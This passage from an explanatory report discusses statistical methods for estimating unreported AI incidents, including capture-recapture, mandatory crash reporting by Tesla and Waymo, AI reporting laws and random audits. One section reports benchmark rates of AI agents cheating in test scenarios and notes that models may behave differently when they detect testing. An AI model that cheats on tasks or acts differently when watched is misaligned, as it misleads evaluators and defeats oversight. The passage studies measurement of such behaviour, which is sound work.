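The result was 9,001 incidents, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from AIM. The researchers merged any AIM record that duplicated an AIID or AIAAIC incident into that incident, so the 6,129 are only the incidents AIM added. Capture-recapture also requires the number of the 2,872 that were also in AIM. An overlap of 500 would give an estimated total of about 38,000 incidents, while an overlap of 1,500 would give about 14,600. Even with the correct overlap, the estimate would be unreliable, because the articles that make the records easy to match also show that the databases share sources.

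### Four lists of deaths at sea

More lists allow a more realistic model. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) used 1,562 deadly incidents from 2014 to 2025 recorded by the Missing Migrants Project, a United Nations database. It sorted the project's sources into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Two lists give only three counts, for incidents only on the first list, only on the second, or on both. Four lists give 15 combinations, and their relative frequencies provide information about how the lists depend on one another.

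Their model divides incidents into hidden classes. One class might contain sinkings of large boats that every organisation hears about, and another might contain sinkings of small boats that only a charity notices. Each list has its own chance of including an incident from each class, and the lists are independent within a class. The classes also differ in the number of deaths, and the mix of classes can change every half-year. Separating incidents into classes addresses the problem in the two-developer table, which mixed newsworthy and obscure incidents.

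The model estimates between 2,170 and 2,952 deadly incidents, so the project had recorded about 53% to 72% of them. The chance that an incident was recorded rose from a little over 60% for incidents with few deaths to about 75% for large ones. A simpler model that treated the lists as independent generally gave estimates near the lower end of the range, as expected if the lists tend to include the same incidents.

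Zens and Sigman note that the method still depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. If newspapers copy charities' reports even within a class, the model overestimates how complete the records are, so its estimate is too low. All four lists come from one project's notes on its sources, so the estimate is of incidents missing from that project's records. It could be wrong if staff sometimes stopped noting sources after finding the first.

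A similar study of the AIID could sort its sources into news, court documents, company statements and research. But the AIID's contributors and editors would have chosen all of these sources, and most incidents would probably appear only under news. Separately collected lists, such as insurance claims or complaints to regulators, would be more useful. Incidents would still be hard to define, because an AI incident can look like an ordinary mistake, whereas a death at sea is usually clear to anyone who learns of it.

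### Ratios within each developer

Researchers could also use the reporting odds ratio from drug safety to compare the mix of failures at two developers without estimating how many incidents are missing. If the ratio of reported privacy leaks to reports of false information is twice as high at developer B as at developer A, leaks may be a particular weakness of B's systems, or B may have been unusually successful at preventing false information.

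In the collection by Allmendinger and colleagues, the chance that a company is named depends strongly on the kind of incident. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that they could match to companies' securities filings, largely because many scams and deepfakes have no named company behind them. System failures make up 13% of all incidents and 30% of the matched ones. The matched incidents alone would therefore give a misleading picture of what goes wrong with AI.

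If malicious use is equally hard to trace for every developer, the odds ratio between developers is unaffected. But if only one of two image generators puts a visible watermark on its pictures, investigators will trace more deepfakes to that one, which will raise its ratio of deepfakes to other incidents even if criminals use both equally. Drug regulators have the same problem when publicity concerns one side effect of one drug. The problem may be common for AI because journalists often associate a particular failure with a particular company, as with Tesla and driver-assistance crashes.

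### Repeat reports of AI incidents

Repeat calls about fallen trees in New York made it possible to estimate how quickly residents report them. The AIID appears to have similar data, since one incident can have many reports. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, it had 4,743 reports of 962 incidents, with an average of about 4.9 per incident and a range of one to 58.

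Treating these reports as independent implies, implausibly, that the database missed only about seven incidents worldwide. If the number of reports per incident followed a Poisson distribution, an average of 4.9 among the recorded incidents would mean that fewer than 1% of all incidents had no reports.

The reports are far from independent. Newspapers pick up one another's stories, and an editor who adds an incident may look for more articles about it. Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had submitted only one report, while a handful had submitted hundreds. The most active were current or former AIID editors. One thorough person may therefore have found many of an incident's reports, so an incident with ten articles may not have had ten separate chances of being discovered.

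Counting the people who independently found an incident would be better than counting articles, but it would not solve the timing problem. News coverage has no clear end point comparable to the city inspecting or repairing a tree. A lawsuit can bring new coverage years after the event, and the number of articles then depends more on the courts than on how easily people noticed the original failure.

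A developer's own complaint records would suit the method better. If many users run into the same fault, the developer knows when the first complaint arrived, how many followed and when it fixed the fault. It could then estimate how long similar faults go unreported in different countries or products. OpenAI's published totals of notices under the EU's Digital Services Act can include several people's reports of the same content, as Trout and colleagues point out, but the totals don't separate the duplicates, so outsiders cannot use them to estimate a reporting rate.

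## Mandatory reports and tests with equal effort

A law can make companies hand over some of the failure records that outsiders lack. Such a law can raise disclosure, one of the filters between an event and a public record, to nearly 100% for every company. It does little to improve detection, because a company can't report a failure it doesn't know about.

Equalising one filter can even make a comparison worse. Suppose two carmakers each have 1,000 serious crashes a year. One carmaker's cars send it data after a crash, so it learns of 900, but it publishes only 20% of them. The other relies on customers' complaints, learns of 300 and publishes 60%. Each therefore has 180 public reports. If a law makes both report every serious crash they know of, the totals become 900 and 300. The public learns of 840 more crashes, but the first carmaker looks three times as dangerous as the second.

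### The US order on crashes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports since June 2021. Its order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road.

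Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash on a public road if the system was in use at any time in the last 30 seconds before it and the outcome meets one of these criteria:

| Outcome | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
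| A tow-away | Within five days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series.

This version took effect in June 2025. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it added the $1,000 threshold and ended most duplicate reports of the same crash by different companies. Tow-aways had also counted for Level 2 systems under the original order, as CarExpert described it in 2022. A fall in reports after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rules alone.

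Tesla's reports rose despite the narrower rules. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) counted 476 crashes for January to June 2025 and 826 for the same months of 2026. More driving with the systems could explain the increase.

### Which crashes a company learns about

A company must report a crash once it receives "notice" of it, even if it hasn't verified the information. Notice can come from the vehicle, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that makers of privately owned cars may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Even then, the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may therefore report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

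In the first release, which covered 392 driver-assistance crashes up to May 2022, CarExpert found that 258 came from remote vehicle data and 139 from complaints or claims. Tesla reported 273 of the crashes, Honda 90 and Subaru 10, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most driver-assist crashes involved Teslas, new data show. But questions abound* (2022).

By September 2026, Tesla had reported nearly 4,000 crashes, about 85% of the industry's total (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). Suppose Tesla learns of 95% of its reportable crashes and other makers learn of 30% of theirs. Tesla would then account for about 64% of the actual crashes. If the others learned of fewer than 17%, Tesla would account for less than half. These detection rates are hypothetical, but they show how far Tesla's share of reported crashes could be from its share of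 actual crashes.

A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends remote data. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators say this has reportedly happened in several fatal Tesla crashes. Tesla could still learn of such a crash from police or news reports, but these may not show whether driver assistance was on.

The order can still reveal AI's role in crashes that news-based databases would probably miss. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, matched Tesla's reports for July 2026 to four fatal crashes that killed seven people. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance had been engaged in all four, but the public had not been told. In one, a Tesla turning left in Maryland failed to yield to a motorcycle, and three people died. The reports don't establish that the software caused the crashes, and Tesla withheld the descriptions that might help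 an editor apply the AIID's but-for test.

### Crash counts without mileage

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. In May 2026, the agency declined to add mileage to the order. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates a company. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes watching for incidents from comparing systems.

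Tesla's monthly total reached a record 236 in July 2026, but Electrek notes that crashes per mile could still be falling. Tesla does not publish mileage that outsiders can audit. It also withholds the software version, so outsiders can't separate Autopilot crashes from Full Self-Driving crashes. Lambert thinks Tesla probably has more driver-assistance mileage than any other carmaker, which would explain at least part of its lead.

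Recent months can also look safer than they were because reports arrive late. One new data release added 139 crashes to Tesla's total for May 2026, bringing it to 207.

A few robotaxi companies do publish mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimated from Waymo's announced milestones that its robotaxis drove about 116 million miles without a human driver in four metropolitan areas during the study period. For a plausible range of 100–130 million miles, Waymo's rate was 4.8 to 6.3 reported crashes per million miles.

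Comparing Waymo's crash rate between cities is safer than comparing Waymo with a carmaker, because one company probably detects crashes similarly everywhere. However, the estimate assigns miles to each city according to its share of Waymo's total mileage up to December 2025. If service in one city has recently grown faster than elsewhere, the estimate understates that city's recent miles and makes its crash rate look too high.

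Waymo's rate also can't be compared directly with police statistics, because the order covers scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a study by Teoh and colleagues that applied the same reporting threshold to both and found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

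### Comparing types of crash

Jang's own study does not need mileage because it examines which types of crash are most common. It began with 3,773 reports on automated driving, filed up to August 2026. Removing older versions of reports, duplicates, and crashes in parking lots or without verified use of the system left 2,668 incidents.

To represent human drivers, Jang used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024, which is the closest equivalent here to the ecologists' planned surveys. Jang included crashes of automated vehicles only if they were severe or likely to qualify for a police report, then used a language model to sort them by type.

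Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The ratio of the driverless share to the human share ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.56. As in the earlier comparison of deepfake scams with robotaxi crashes, these ratios do not show which group has more failures overall.

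Rear-end crashes provide a rough substitute for mileage. Among severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal. The method assumes that the number of times a vehicle is hit from behind rises in proportion to how much it drives. If driverless cars get hit more often because they brake more abruptly, the method would exaggerate their advantage.

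Jang also found that companies fill in the same form differently. For cars without a human driver inside, Waymo enters "none" as the driver type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selected only the crashes from 2021 to 2024 marked "none" would get 455 from Waymo and one from another company.

Even a reporting trigger that seems objective, such as towing, can reflect company practice. A tow truck removed only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes and the other party's vehicle in 159. Robotaxi companies tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. A company that can restart its cars remotely could therefore have fewer reportable tow-aways without being safer.

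### Legal duties to report AI incidents

Developers of chatbots and other general-purpose AI have narrower duties. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting laws only in the European Union, California and New York. New York's law had not yet taken effect. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the later status of the two state laws.

| Law | Who must report | Main triggers | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
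|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of infrastructure | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and sometimes deployers | Serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death and 2 for major infrastructure disruption | Original start August 2026; the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules |
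| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws requires authorities to publish the individual reports, so mainly regulators could compare them. California will publish anonymised annual summaries, which could show a trend but not which developer was responsible.

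Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Article 73 has the most potential for comparing regions, because one definition would apply in all 27 EU countries and high-risk systems include ordinary uses such as hiring and credit scoring. But the reports go to national authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine them. They also consider the definition of a serious incident too narrow, since it excludes many harms that most people would call serious. Regulators would still need figures on how much each country uses these systems.

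Under Article 55, the reports go to one office, which could compare developers if it also had usage figures. But a developer may not see what happens when another company builds its model into a product, so companies that sell directly to the public might learn of more incidents than those that mainly supply other businesses.

The American laws are unlikely to provide useful regional comparisons. They cover many of the same companies, whose systems can cause harm anywhere, so a difference between California's total and New York's could reflect different rules.

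Comparing developers under these laws would also be hard because the events should be rare. Suppose one developer averages two reportable incidents a year and another averages one. Under the Poisson model, the developer with the higher average would have more incidents in about 61% of years, the two would tie in 21%, and the developer with the lower average would have more in 18%.

### Giving every model the same test

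A tester who runs the models and records every attempt does not have to wait for a company to notice a failure. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
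| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

As in Anthropic's simulated break-in, press attention and disclosure policy cannot explain these differences, and the number of runs provides the exposure that incident databases lack. But a person or a program still has to recognise cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for it in the institute's own tests, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower bounds because the language model may miss some cases.

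The rule for uneven reporting also applies to uneven detection in tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash's measured cheating rate is about 78 times GPT-6.2 Astra's, so uneven detection could explain the whole gap only if the tester were about 78 times as likely to catch Flash's cheating as Astra's. Gemini 4 Neon's measured rate is about twice Claude Fable 5.2's. A tester who caught nearly all of Neon's cheating and half of Fable's could produce that gap even if both models cheated equally often.

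The scores also depend on which scenarios are chosen. If each of the 25 scenarios has the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. Replacing a single scenario could therefore close the gap between Fable and Neon, however many times Gray Swan repeated the tests.

Google's two models show why a developer may not have a single meaningful rate. Their average rate, weighted by use, would be about 57% if Flash accounted for 90% of their combined use and about 13% if it accounted for 10%. Choosing between those figures requires usage data.

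The percentages also don't measure harm. Cheating on a programming exercise may hurt nobody, while a single false statement about a medicine could be fatal. The number of real incidents depends too on how often users put a model in a situation where it might cheat. A model that cheats in 1% of such situations and faces 100 million a year would cheat 1 million times, while one that cheats in 8% and faces 5 million would cheat 400,000 times. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

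Tests could also help compare regions. A tester could translate the same scenarios into Spanish and Hindi to see whether safeguards fail more often in some languages. This would measure part of the difference in event rates without depending on journalists in each country, but it would miss differences in what people use AI for.

### Random audits of real use

A random audit would measure failures in actual use. Independent reviewers would draw a random sample of conversations or agent runs from each developer and country, then judge them all by the same definition of harm. The number of incidents found would not depend on whether users complained or journalists took an interest.

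Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 runs of one developer's agent in each of two countries and find 20 harmful runs in the first and 40 in the second. The second country's estimated rate is twice as high, with a 95% interval for the ratio from about 1.2 to 3.4. If the agent runs 50 million times a year in the first country and 10 million times in the second, the estimated annual totals are 100,000 and 40,000 harmful runs.

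The audit can then calibrate the voluntary reports, much as planned surveys did for the eucalypt records. If a public database has 200 reports from the first country and 20 from the second, the estimated reporting probabilities are 0.2% and 0.05%. Another developer might refuse an audit and have 40 reports from the first country and 10 from the second. If the same fourfold difference in reporting applies, its systems caused about the same number of harmful events in both countries. Auditing a few developers of different sizes would help test whether the difference is the same across developers.

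Serious harms may be too rare for a simple random sample to catch. If one run in a million causes such harm, reviewers would need to examine about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. They could examine fewer by sampling suspicious runs more heavily, as long as they also sampled the rest.

Suppose software flags 10,000 of 1 million runs as suspicious. Reviewers check 1,000 of the flagged runs and find 100 harmful ones, which implies about 1,000 among all the flagged runs. They also check 9,000 of the 990,000 unflagged runs and find one harmful run, which implies about 110 among all the unflagged runs. Because that estimate is based on only one case, its 95% interval is about 3 to 610. But without the unflagged sample, the audit would again count only what the developer's software can detect.

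Auditors would need detailed records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent uses, and make them available to investigators. These records are meant to help explain the causes of particular incidents, but reviewers of a random sample could use them too. One obstacle is that the logs can include private conversations and browsing histories. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would help calibrate incident counts only if auditors sampled actual use as well as checking companies' procedures.

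This approach would be practical to try on driver assistance, because police already record many serious crashes without knowing whether such a system was on. Investigators could randomly sample crashes involving cars equipped with driver assistance, recover the cars' stored data, and check which reportable crashes were in NHTSA's files. If they found 40 reportable crashes for one manufacturer and 8 were in the files, that manufacturer's estimated reporting probability would be 20%. Doing the same for Tesla would show how much of its 85% share comes from better detection.

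For many other uses of AI, the developer's logs would not show the harm. A log may record that a model gave an applicant a low credit score, but not that the score was wrong or that the applicant lost a home as a result. Auditors would have to follow up with a sample of the people affected, including those who never complained.
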